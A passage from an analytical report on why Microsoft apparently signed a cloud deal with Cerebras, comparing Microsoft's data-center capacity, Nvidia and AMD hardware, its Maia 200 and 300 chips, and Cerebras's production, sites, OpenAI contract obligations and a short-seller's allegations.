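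An accounting change may also have lowered the figure for spending on long-lived assets. In July, Microsoft extended the estimated useful life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. Companies generally count a lease as capital spending if it covers most of the building's useful life, commonly 75 percent or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so Microsoft could rent the same building and no longer count the lease as capital spending. The fall in spending on long-lived assets is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft is adding fewer buildings.

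As of 30 June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $196.6 billion three months earlier, according to 鲍 in *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*. Most are for data centers, and some depend on conditions in the contracts. Microsoft can't put machines in these data centers until the landlords finish the buildings.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that the company had added another gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter and was on track to roughly double its total in two years. Bloomberg has reported that Microsoft plans to reach 38 gigawatts by 2032 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032*). ServerNews' *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году* (2026) puts the current total at about 12 gigawatts and notes that both totals include rented sites. Bloomberg's report relies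 on unnamed people familiar with the plan, so it is less certain than the figures from the earnings calls. The plan would require adding four to five gigawatts a year, about the pace of the June quarter or slightly faster. These totals cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

Microsoft has underestimated before how long the shortage would last. It had expected supply to catch up during the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, but in October 2025 Hood told analysts that the shortage would last at least until the end of that year, CIO Dive reported. Demand still exceeded supply when the year ended. After the July call, Foley (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concluded that customers should expect constraints for the foreseeable future.

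Microsoft has lost business because of the shortage. According to 鲍, the company has restricted new cloud subscriptions in important American and European markets, and some customers who couldn't get more capacity in the regions they wanted signed with competitors. Azure's revenue still grew 48 percent in the September quarter, and Microsoft had $677 billion of signed commercial contracts left to fulfill, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release. The AI company Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, Herrera reports, so some of the capacity Microsoft is adding already has a buyer.

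### Nvidia and AMD machines

Microsoft was an early buyer of Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra system that Cerebras now uses for prefill in its partnership with Nvidia. Executives described Microsoft's first large GB300 cluster on the October 2025 call (*Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*). The cluster had more than 4,600 GPUs, or about 64 racks, for OpenAI's work.

Microsoft's best-known AI site is Fairwater, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. In October 2025, Microsoft expected it to open the following year and eventually reach 2 gigawatts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. A dedicated network connects it to a companion site in Atlanta. If Microsoft used only GB300 racks at 135 kilowatts each, and cooling and other overheads added a fifth to that, 2 gigawatts would power about 12,000 racks, or almost 900,000 GPUs. This is only an illustration, because Microsoft will install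 several generations of hardware there as the site grows.

Nvidia's next rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nadella said in July that Microsoft would be among the first cloud providers to deploy it, but he didn't say how many racks it had ordered. Microsoft also doesn't publish what it pays Nvidia. Its spending on short-lived assets, about $34 billion in the September quarter, includes CPUs, AMD accelerators and its own Maia chips. If half went to Nvidia, that would be $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. That share is an assumption, but even a much lower one would make Nvidia a very large supplier.

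Microsoft can also buy AMD systems in volume as an alternative to Nvidia's. In July, Nadella named AMD's Helios racks alongside Vera Rubin, and Morgan reported Microsoft's plans for large AMD clusters. Helios uses GPUs with HBM, so it competes with Nvidia's main products more directly than a Cerebras wafer does.

### Capacity rented from specialist providers

Microsoft also rents Nvidia GPUs from smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds. The table gives the terms of four agreements as the companies first announced them in 2025. ServerNews also lists CoreWeave among Microsoft's suppliers.

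| Provider | Announced | Original terms | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | September 2025 | $17.4 billion through 2031, with an option for about $2 billion more | New Jersey |
| Nscale | October 2025 | about 200,000 GB300 GPUs | Texas, Portugal, Britain and Norway |
| IREN | November 2025 | $9.7 billion over five years | Childress, Texas |
| Lambda | November 2025 | billions of dollars, for tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs | not disclosed |

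Microsoft didn't get the machines as soon as it signed these contracts. IREN, a former bitcoin mining company, reported only $200 million of AI cloud revenue in the September 2026 quarter. It also postponed its target of more than $4 billion a year to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN has other customers, so its delay may or may not be among the ones Hood mentioned.

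EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with these providers. If Microsoft is renting from Cerebras, it has added a specialist supplier around the time it was reconsidering others. This is conjecture, but Microsoft may want suppliers that offer something its own GPU clusters don't.

### How Cerebras compares in scale

Cerebras's plan to triple its revenue implies about $2.85 billion from all customers in 2027. In August, management was already targeting more than threefold growth, according to 杨 in *Cerebras电话会*. The $2.85 billion is about 1.7 percent of the $170 billion that Microsoft expects to spend on capital assets in 2026, and less than the roughly $3.5 billion a year implied by Microsoft's original contract with Nebius. Even if Cerebras grew fivefold, its revenue would be under 3 percent of Microsoft's capital spending.

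The comparison shows only relative size. If Microsoft rents the machines, most of the cost will be an operating expense and won't appear in capital spending. Microsoft will also account for only part of Cerebras's revenue. If Microsoft pays $300 million in the first year, that will equal less than 0.2 percent of its capital spending.

Microsoft added more power capacity in the June quarter alone than the 750 megawatts that Cerebras will supply to OpenAI over several years.

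These figures show that Cerebras can't replace a meaningful share of Microsoft's Nvidia purchases or end Microsoft's general shortage of capacity, at least in 2027, so neither goal explains the deal for that period.

Cerebras machines worth $300 million could still supply one fast service. Contrary Research estimates that a CS-3 costs at least $1.5 million, so $300 million would buy at most 200. Xie and colleagues estimate that a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 40 wafers, so 200 machines could run five copies. Each copy could serve 256 requests at once, or 1,280 in total. GitHub Copilot has 50 million users, so a service of that size would have to be a premium option for a small minority of them.

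The deal is also small enough for Microsoft, which spends $170 billion a year, to sign without being sure that the unfamiliar machine will work out.

### Chips or buildings

Feldman's argument about GPU lead times is mainly an argument for selling machines, since Wheatley reported that he saw the opportunity "particularly on the hardware side". Faster delivery from Cerebras would help Microsoft if it had powered buildings ready for more chips, but not if it already had chips it lacked the powered space to install.

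Hood said in the autumn of 2025 that Microsoft was short of space or power, not GPUs, according to CRN. Nadella said in a podcast interview at about that time that Microsoft could end up with chips in inventory that it had nowhere to plug in.

Chips and memory became harder to get in 2026. In a June interview summarized in 虎嗅网's *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026), Feldman said the price of HBM had risen four- or fivefold. Only three companies make it, and he said a new factory takes five years to build. Cerebras's wafers don't use HBM, so the company avoids this shortage. But Feldman called chip manufacturing capacity an even tighter bottleneck, and Cerebras faces it too, because it relies on TSMC, as Nvidia does.

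Microsoft's comments support part of this account. Hood said memory and storage had become more expensive, so a machine without HBM may now compare better on price than a year earlier. But higher prices don't show that Microsoft couldn't get GPUs, and its spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled from a year before.

Nadella said in July that Microsoft had cut the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use by nearly half in its largest regions over the past year. Fewer chips are probably sitting in warehouses than in 2025, which weakens the case that a lack of buildings is the only constraint on capacity.

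Still, most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that Microsoft is mainly short of buildings and power. It restricted subscriptions in particular regions, and a company that lacked only chips could send new ones wherever customers needed them. It has also leased an unusually large amount of space that isn't ready. The late deliveries from other companies are harder to interpret, because Hood didn't say whether those suppliers were waiting for chips or for buildings. Microsoft probably lacks both chips and powered space in some places, but is shorter of powered space overall.

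How Cerebras can help with this depends on where its machines are. If Microsoft is renting time at Cerebras's own sites, the deal provides power and space as well as processors, so it helps with either shortage. But *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Cerebras has been short of data center space too. It may be competing for the same sites as Microsoft and Microsoft's other suppliers.

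If Microsoft is installing the machines in its own buildings, they use power that could have gone to GPUs. Forty CS-3s use as much power as seven GB300 racks, which hold about 500 GPUs in total. Microsoft would use that power for CS-3s only if customers paid enough extra for speed, or if it had a site with power but no GPUs to put there.

Feldman's lead-time argument therefore applies best to a hardware sale, but the available evidence slightly favors a rental. A general need for capacity can explain why Microsoft would consider another supplier, but not why it chose one with such unusual machines when the same money would have bought a larger amount of ordinary output from a GPU cloud.

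### Nvidia's hardware based on Groq's technology

Microsoft could also get faster decode from Nvidia. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a California company whose processors keep models in SRAM, and hired its founder and other senior staff. CNBC put the deal's value at about $20 billion. In March 2026, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack based on that technology, and planned to start shipping it in the second half of the year.

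The rack has 256 processors, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM and about 150 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A CS-4 also holds its three wafers in one rack, so the two racks can be compared directly.

| Per rack | Groq 3 LPX | Cerebras CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 | 3 wafers |
| SRAM | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 38 PB/s | about 130 PB/s |

The Cerebras rack has more than three times the bandwidth, but because of coordination delays it won't necessarily generate text three times as fast.

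Nvidia also divides the work differently from Cerebras. Its Vera Rubin GPUs stay involved throughout decode instead of handing over the KV cache after prefill. They keep the cache in their HBM and do the calculations that use it, while the LPX processors handle the large blocks of weights in each layer. Long prompts therefore don't fill up the SRAM, which is an advantage for coding tools. But the two racks have to exchange data at every layer for every token, so even a short network delay adds up.

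Nvidia claimed in March that adding LPX racks to Vera Rubin could deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its earlier Blackwell systems on trillion-parameter models. This figure was a projection for a product that hadn't shipped. The comparison also favors LPX because GPUs become very inefficient when each user needs high speed, and it doesn't show how LPX compares with Cerebras.

Microsoft has not announced an order for LPX. Nadella's prepared remarks in July mentioned Vera Rubin and Helios as upcoming systems but not LPX. Microsoft would be an obvious buyer, since it is a large Vera Rubin customer and LPX works with those racks and comes from the same supplier.

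Cerebras's advantage in October was that it had been running OpenAI's models for customers since February, while Nvidia's product was new. Microsoft may have wanted a service for early 2027 without depending on the first shipments of a new machine, but neither company has said so. A cloud company of Microsoft's size could also easily buy both.

### Bargaining power over Nvidia

A small contract with Cerebras could pay for itself if it led Nvidia to lower its prices even slightly. If Microsoft spends $68 billion a year on Nvidia hardware, as assumed above, a 1 percent discount would save it $680 million a year, which is probably more than it will pay Cerebras in 2027.

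Microsoft has good reason to want this leverage. Feldman said in his June interview that Nvidia supports newer cloud companies to create competition for the established ones. Feldman's company competes with Nvidia, but Microsoft's situation fits his description, since it rents Nvidia GPUs from companies that also compete with Azure. Microsoft's purchases from AMD and its investment in Maia suggest it doesn't want to depend on one supplier.

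Cerebras supplies too little to give Microsoft much leverage over Nvidia's prices. Nvidia would lower them only if it believed that Microsoft could otherwise move a substantial amount of work elsewhere. Cerebras's entire forecast revenue for 2027 is about 4 percent of the assumed $68 billion, and OpenAI has already claimed much of what Cerebras can supply. While GPUs remain scarce, Nvidia could also find other buyers for any that Microsoft turned down. AMD and Maia chips give Microsoft more leverage because it can use them for a much wider range of work.

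Nvidia's partnership with Cerebras weakens the argument further. Each group of wafers that uses Nvidia GPUs for prefill adds some demand for them, so Nvidia can benefit from a Cerebras sale. The partnership became public only after Microsoft signed, but it suggests Nvidia doesn't see Cerebras mainly as a threat to its GPU business.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft has received better terms from Nvidia because of Cerebras, though such terms would normally be confidential. Cerebras is a direct substitute for LPX, so any leverage is most likely to be over LPX's price. By the time Microsoft negotiates a large LPX order, it could know from its own Cerebras service how much customers will pay for speed and how much that speed costs to provide.

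## Microsoft's own Maia accelerators

On 12 October 2026, Microsoft announced that its own Maia chips would become the main hardware for running AI across its products, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). It signed with Cerebras the same month. Microsoft has a use for both designs because they do different jobs. It built Maia mainly to lower the cost of each token. Maia reads a model from HBM, so it has much the same limit as a GPU on how quickly it can answer one user.

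### Why a cloud company designs its own chip

The main reason is cost per token. Avoiding a chipmaker's margin saves money only if the company uses enough chips to spread the cost of designing them. If the design and its software cost $2 billion, that adds $20,000 to each chip over 100,000 chips, which could cancel most of the saving, but only $2,000 over a million chips.

A company with its own chip also has more control over supply, because it doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate GPUs. But it still depends on TSMC and on suppliers of HBM. Each Maia 200 uses six HBM stacks from SK Hynix, according to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. Cerebras's wafers use no HBM, so they diversify Microsoft's supply in a way that Maia can't, though only in small volumes.

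Finally, Microsoft can design the chip for its own data centers and software. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) explains that Maia 200 shares a standard rack and power design with Azure's GPUs, runs under the same management software and works in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled buildings. Microsoft can install it in most places that have spare power. A CS-3 is much harder to place because it needs a strong flow of cool water.

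### Maia 200

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. SemiAnalysis described the chip and Microsoft's purchases from AMD at the time as parts of an effort to rely less on Nvidia.

Its successor, Maia 200, followed in January 2026. These are the specifications in Microsoft's two launch posts.

| | Maia 200 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 3-nanometer |
| HBM | 216 GB, read at 7 TB/s |
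| SRAM | 272 MB |
| Computing power | about 10 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, about 5 with 8-bit numbers |
| Power | 750 watts |
| Network | 1.4 TB/s in each direction, linking up to 6,144 chips |

The chip is fastest at low precision. It reaches about 1.3 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, an eighth of its 4-bit speed. Its low-precision speed suits inference, because many models stay accurate with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

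Software controls what the SRAM holds, so engineers can keep intermediate results there and move less data to and from the HBM. The SRAM is much faster than the HBM, at 80 terabytes per second according to Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026). But it holds only 272 megabytes, less than 0.3 percent of a 100-gigabyte model, so nearly all the weights must still come from HBM for every token.

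Direct links join Maia chips in groups of four, and Ethernet switches connect the groups. One Maia 200 can send about nine times as much data per second over its network as an entire WSE-3 can send off the wafer. Microsoft can therefore split each layer of a model across several chips, which Cerebras avoids doing across wafers. Dighe and Levin say they left out the second network that training clusters use, which saves money and power.

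Microsoft presented test results for its Maia 200 chip at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, in August. Matrix multiplication ran close to the chip's theoretical maximum, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones, peaked at 1.65 petaflops. These are Microsoft's own tests of single operations, so they don't show how fast the chip runs a whole model.

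The most important claim in Microsoft's *Maia 200* is that the accelerator delivers 30 percent better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today". If that is right, the same work costs about 23 percent less. Microsoft doesn't name the older hardware. It may be the GB300, since Microsoft had installed a large GB300 cluster by October 2025, but neither post confirms this. The posts also don't specify the model, the speed each user received or the costs Microsoft counted.

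Part of the gain could come from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from a better chip. Microsoft saves the money either way, unless the figure excludes Maia's development costs.

### Where Maia 200 runs

Microsoft first installed Maia 200 near Des Moines, Iowa, and planned to add a site near Phoenix, Arizona. *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026) reports that by October Microsoft had Maia chips in regions of the United States, Europe and Australia. The chips run OpenAI models, Microsoft's own MAI models and open models. At launch, Microsoft also planned to use them to generate training data for its next models and for reinforcement learning.

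Microsoft has been slow to adopt the chip in its products. In January, the company named Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot as the services that would benefit. Nine months later, Chiappetta wrote that the chip was running "limited" Copilot workloads. Foundry and GitHub Copilot were due to follow by the end of 2026, according to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026). These two services are also the most likely candidates for Cerebras's machines.

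ServeTheHome wrote in August that Microsoft was still "preparing to deploy" Maia 200. This conflicts with Microsoft's account of the Iowa site, and it was probably loose wording in an article written live from the talk.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have said how many Maia 200s it has installed. Peddie notes that Microsoft also hasn't said what share of its AI work will run on Maia, and that it named no outside customers when it announced the next version. In January, Microsoft invited developers, startups and academics to try Maia's programming tools, which include a simulator. Outside businesses may soon use Maia without knowing it when they call a model through Foundry.

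### Maia 300 and the plan for 2027

Microsoft plans to start deploying Maia 300 in production in 2027. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 18 terabytes per second, two and a half times as fast as Maia 200. Maia 300 has the same memory capacity as Nvidia's Rubin GPU but about 20 percent less bandwidth (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). A rack holds 96 chips, twice as many as a Maia 200 rack, and draws up to 167 kilowatts.

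Microsoft may deploy more than a million Maia chips in 2027 for its internal AI services, Reuters (2026) reported. *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported in August that the company was seeking TSMC capacity for more than 300,000. Microsoft may have raised its plans since then, or the larger number may be an upper limit that depends on suppliers. Before cooling, a million chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts and 300,000 would need about 0.5, roughly as much as 20,000 CS-3s.

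There is no clear sign of a delay so far. Abdullahi expected Microsoft to unveil the chip as soon as September, and it did so on 12 October.

Microsoft claims that a Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Peddie's breakdown makes this plausible. With twice as many chips and 2.5 times the bandwidth per chip, the new rack has five times the total memory bandwidth. The remaining factor of 1.4 would have to come from other improvements, such as storing numbers in fewer bits.

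The efficiency claims are harder to interpret. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft says Maia 300 will produce 40 percent more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU systems, and that practitioners have questioned the comparison. Microsoft also claims that Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs on some office features, and that Maia 300 is more than 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200. Multiplying those two figures would make Maia 300 more than four times as efficient as the GPUs, whereas the 40 percent claim would make it only 1.4 times as efficient.

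Microsoft must therefore have used much more efficient GPUs or different workloads for the second comparison. Rubin GPUs would be a natural baseline for a 2027 chip. If Microsoft used them, Maia's lead over the GPUs available at its launch will be much smaller than the Maia 200 figure suggests.

### How fast Maia can answer one user

The limit on decode speed is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. These are the limits for the earlier example of a dense model with 100 billion one-byte weights, leaving out the KV cache.

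| Hardware | Combined memory bandwidth | Limit for one user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One Maia 200 | 7 TB/s | 70 |
| One GPU | 8 TB/s | 80 |
| One Maia 300 | 18 TB/s | 180 |
| Eight Maia 200s | 56 TB/s | 560 |
| Eight GPUs | 64 TB/s | 640 |
| Eight Maia 300s | 144 TB/s | 1,440 |
| Three WSE-3 wafers, used in turn | 21,000 TB/s | 210,000, or about 36,000 after arithmetic and transfers |

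Maia 200 is slightly slower than the GPU by this measure, and Maia 300 is more than twice as fast, but both are far slower than the wafers. The actual gap is much smaller than in the table because coordination delays keep the wafers far below their limit.

Microsoft could split the model over more chips. A full rack of 48 Maia 200s has a limit of 3,360 tokens per second, but the chips have to exchange results after each part of a layer. Assuming each exchange takes 5 microseconds, a model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend 0.8 milliseconds per token on these exchanges. That would lower the limit to about 900 tokens per second for the rack and about 390 for eight chips.

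So HBM doesn't rule out a fast Maia service, though real services usually fall well short of such limits. There don't appear to be any independent measurements of Maia's speed for one user.

Microsoft could also imitate Cerebras by keeping the whole model in SRAM. For 100 gigabytes of weights, it would need at least 368 Maia 200s, or almost eight racks. Their combined SRAM bandwidth would be about 29 petabytes per second, more than a WSE-3 has. But the chips alone would draw 276 kilowatts, versus about 75 for three wafers, and they would have to communicate over a network instead of across a single piece of silicon. Microsoft has been moving away from that design. NAND Research reports that Maia 100 had about 500 megabytes of SRAM, nearly twice as much as Maia 200, while its HBM held only 64 gigabytes.

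### Cheap volume and fast answers

Maia 200's design fits the idea that Maia is for cheap, high-volume inference and Cerebras is for the fastest response to each user. With 8-bit numbers, Maia 200 can do about 700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A one-byte weight needs only two operations per token, so serving one user takes about 0.3 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Using all of it would take a batch of around 360 users, even ignoring the time spent reading their caches, while the WSE-3 reaches its arithmetic limit with one user.

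Microsoft also advertises Maia mostly in terms of tokens per dollar and per watt. According to *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026, quoted in Deutscher), storing numbers in fewer bits allows larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous sessions in the same power budget. The 1.7-fold efficiency claim for Maia 200 covers features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork, where many people make ordinary requests.

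But Microsoft also intends Maia for time-sensitive work. Peddie lists chats that need quick replies and agents that carry out many steps among Microsoft's intended uses for Maia 300. Maia can provide ordinary conversational speed to many people at once, so Cerebras is worth its price only to customers who will pay for several times that speed. That group will shrink as Maia 300 gets faster in practice.

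Nine months before the Cerebras deal, Dighe and Levin similarly wrote that interactive assistants, bulk summarization and long reasoning place different demands on hardware, and that companies need "a portfolio approach". They were introducing Maia, not arguing for wafer-scale systems, but this is the closest Microsoft has come to explaining publicly why it might want both Maia and Cerebras systems.

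Maia 300 would also make it easier to use Maia and Cerebras systems together. It can run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and move the KV cache between them over its Ethernet network. Microsoft's engineers will therefore have software that exports a cache from Maia, which is part of what they would need to decode on Cerebras machines. Maia 200 uses Microsoft's own protocol on top of Ethernet, and if Maia 300 does too, they would have to convert the traffic to the RDMA that Cerebras uses. Microsoft has not announced a plan to combine the two systems in this way.

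### Whether the deal reflects badly on Maia

Microsoft may instead have gone to Cerebras because Maia was late or not good enough. The best evidence that it was late is the slow adoption of Maia 200. More than two years passed between the announcements of Maia 100 and Maia 200, and nine months after the second announcement, Foundry still didn't have Maia 200. Microsoft also hasn't said how many it has installed, which would make sense if the number were small.

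However, the timing of the Cerebras deal makes it a poor remedy for a Maia delay. The deal should start producing revenue in early 2027, the year Maia 300 is due. The machines could cover a gap of some months, but GPUs could do so more easily because they already run Microsoft's models. The deal is also far too small to replace a late Maia program. At most, $300 million would buy 200 CS-3s, which together draw about 5 megawatts, while Microsoft is planning for gigawatts of Maia.

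A more convincing claim is that Maia is insufficient only for the fastest service. Nothing public shows Maia serving a large model at 750 or 1,000 tokens per second per user, speeds that Cerebras has been selling. But a company can buy special hardware for its fastest service and still have a good chip for everything else. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology to get faster decode than its GPUs provide, and Amazon is pairing its own Trainium chips with CS-3s.

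On balance, the deal is weak evidence about whether Maia is succeeding. The case that Maia is struggling would be stronger if Maia 300 were delayed until 2028, or if Microsoft started using Cerebras for ordinary Copilot requests that Maia should handle more cheaply.

### Nvidia, Maia and Cerebras compared

The roles in this table are inferences from the designs and from Microsoft's announcements, except that the one for Cerebras is conjecture.

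| | Nvidia GPUs | Maia | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role at Microsoft | Training, and inference for almost any model | High-volume inference, mainly for Microsoft's own products | Premium services for customers who will pay for speed |
| Memory per processor | GB300: 288 GB of HBM at 8 TB/s | Maia 200: 216 GB of HBM at 7 TB/s; Maia 300: 288 GB at 18 TB/s | WSE-3: 44 GB of SRAM at 21,000 TB/s |
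| Main strength | Flexible, with software that supports most new models | Low cost per token by Microsoft's account, and easy to install in Azure's data centers | Fastest text generation for one user |
| Main weakness | Nvidia's margin and long delivery times | Limited use so far, and no independent speed tests | Large models and long prompts need many expensive wafers |
| How Microsoft obtains it | Buys from Nvidia and rents from specialist clouds | Designs it and has TSMC make it | Cloud agreement, slightly more likely a rental than a purchase |

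## Whether Cerebras can deliver the capacity

Cerebras was already behind schedule on capacity for OpenAI when it signed its deal with Microsoft. Its managers blame a shortage of data centers with power rather than of machines. The figures support this explanation for late 2026, but manufacturing could become the limit by mid-2027. If Microsoft is renting capacity, it will compete with OpenAI for the same data center space. Hosting the machines itself would avoid most of that problem but leave Microsoft more exposed if they wear out early.

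### From wafer to finished machine

TSMC makes the WSE-3 on its 5-nanometer process, and each wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a machine serving Microsoft in March 2027 needs a wafer that TSMC started in 2026. Cerebras announced in August that it had secured the TSMC supply it needed to keep growing, but did not say how many wafers that included. Cerebras also does not depend on HBM, 3-nanometer manufacturing or CoWoS (TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its HBM on one base), all of which are in short supply.

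Contract manufacturers turn the wafers into computers. Cerebras has added production lines at three of them, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, and aimed to raise capacity more than tenfold during 2026. At Flex's plant in Milpitas, California, workers assemble the mechanical parts, install power and liquid cooling, check the optical network links and test the complete rack, according to Converge Digest. The expansion includes space for burn-in, which means running new machines hard so that weak ones fail before they ship.

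A tenfold increase in production would be just about enough to fill the data centers Cerebras plans. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At Xie and colleagues' estimate of $450,000 in parts per CS-3, that would pay for at most 1,200 machines, on top of the hundred or so that Cerebras probably sold. Ten times that total is about 13,000 machines every six months. With a fifth more power added for cooling, they would use about 390 megawatts of data center capacity if they were CS-3s, or about 700 megawatts if each were a CS-4 wafer, which draws more power. Cerebras plans 700 megawatts in total, most of it open by mid-2027, so the new production lines would have to run near full capacity almost from the start.

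They will also have to change products twice in 2027, to the CS-4 early in the year and to the CS-5 around the middle. The CS-4 was about to enter volume production in November, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). The CS-4 won't relieve the shortage of buildings much, because it needs nearly as much power as the CS-3 for the same work.

For now, the fourth-quarter forecast is the best evidence that Cerebras has more machines than it has room for. Hardware revenue is forecast to roughly double while cloud revenue stays at about $145 million. Cloud services earn better margins than hardware sales, so Cerebras would presumably keep more of the machines for its own cloud if it had room.

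### Where the data centers are

In August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts open or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November the planned total was 700 megawatts, most of it already under contract, according to ServerNews.

| Site | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City | 10 MW at first | Opened in 2025, with expansion starting at once |
| Columbiana, Alabama | 40 MW | Lease reported in May 2026 |
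| Canada, France and Norway | not given by site | In November, due to open within months |
| Finland | 165 MW | Planned |
| São Paulo, Brazil | not given | In November, contract close to completion |

Feldman described the Oklahoma City site to SiliconANGLE (2025). The plan for 2027 amounts to 70 sites of that original size.

Cerebras has also moved its expansion abroad. In March 2025, it expected to have 85 percent of its capacity in the United States. Now more than 75 percent of the capacity planned for 2027, or at least 525 megawatts, is in other countries. ServerNews notes that American politics has made data centers harder to build. StorageNewsletter's *RAISE Summit 2026* (2026) gives a European target of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, part of it for OpenAI. Unless the European plan has grown since July, Canada, Brazil and other countries must account for more than 300 megawatts.

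Cerebras has missed opening dates before. It planned to open a European site in the fourth quarter of 2025, but by July 2026 it was promising its first European capacity for the end of 2026. Another delay of about a year would push a site due in January 2027 into 2028.

### What Cerebras owes OpenAI

OpenAI's contract is for 750 megawatts, more than all the capacity Cerebras plans to have in 2027. Cerebras values it at more than $20 billion. Bloomberg reported in January that the companies would build the capacity in stages through 2028. Each stage, or tranche, has its own delivery date, and the contract penalizes lateness as follows:

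1. Cerebras misses the delivery date for a tranche.
2. If it still hasn't delivered after 30 days, OpenAI begins to earn service credits, which reduce what it has to pay.
3. If it still hasn't delivered after 90 days, OpenAI may cancel the late tranche. The rest of the contract stays in force.

Cerebras disclosed in its quarterly filing that credits began accruing on 1 October 2026, before adjustment for delays that the contract excuses. That adjustment could reduce the final credits. Cerebras also disclosed that OpenAI could gain the right to cancel less than 5 percent of its commitment in 2026.

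The missed delivery date would have been around the start of September, 30 days before 1 October. If the 90 days also run from that date, OpenAI could have canceled the tranche from about 30 November, unless Cerebras had delivered it by then or had an excuse. ServerNews reported in mid-November that no customer had yet canceled anything.

Five percent of the contract is about 37 megawatts and $1 billion. Losing it would hurt Cerebras, which expects slightly less than $1 billion of core revenue in 2026, although the lost payments would have been spread over several years.

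OpenAI probably doesn't want to cancel its agreement with Cerebras. It expanded the agreement in the third quarter, and Cerebras still lacks the capacity for a full launch of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. According to ServerNews, Cerebras could technically run the mode for GPT-6 Astra but lacks the capacity for that too. Canceling would leave OpenAI with even less capacity when it already has too little. The right to cancel is more useful to OpenAI as leverage for earlier delivery or a better price.

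### Capacity for Microsoft in early 2027

If Cerebras hosts the machines for Microsoft, it has to find space for them while it is still behind on delivering capacity to OpenAI. New capacity was not due before December, and each further day of delay on an OpenAI tranche may cost Cerebras money. Microsoft's contract may have penalties too, but Cerebras has a strong reason to give OpenAI the first new space.

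A first service for Microsoft could still fit, because it could be small. One copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 40 wafers, uses roughly 1.2 megawatts including cooling. Ten copies would use 12 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the planned total. A new Canadian site would suit them because it would be close to American users.

Cerebras could also free space at its existing sites by moving prefill to GPUs. When it did this for gpt-oss-120b in November, it measured a fivefold rise in throughput per megawatt. At that rate, a service with steady traffic would need a fifth of the power. Other models may gain less, and demand may grow to fill the freed space, but this is one of the few ways to add capacity without waiting for a new building.

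A small rented service therefore seems realistic in the first quarter, but a large one doesn't seem realistic before the middle of 2027 unless OpenAI gives up some of its place in the queue.

Microsoft could avoid this queue by hosting the machines itself. AWS has chosen that arrangement, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Cerebras would only have to build and ship the computers, which it appears able to do, and Microsoft would supply the power and cold water. Microsoft is also short of powered space, but 12 megawatts is little more than 1 percent of the capacity it added in the June quarter. The main delay would be preparing the cooling and network.

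The shortage makes a hosted deal somewhat more plausible than Cerebras's phrase "cloud deal" suggests. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a small first service could start on time whether or not the deal is hosted.

### The claim that the wafers fail early

On 28 October 2026, the investment firm Culper Research disclosed a short position in Cerebras (EconoTimes, *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems*, 2026), which meant it would profit if the share price fell. In a report published that day, Culper alleged that Cerebras's wafers last only 1.5 to 2.5 years in use. The shares fell 5.7 percent, to $112.56.

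Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026), a law firm's notice seeking shareholders as clients, repeats one of Culper's main allegations, that Cerebras makes its wafers run "dummy operations" to stop them from cooling and cracking. This would keep the machines near peak power all the time and wear them out quickly.

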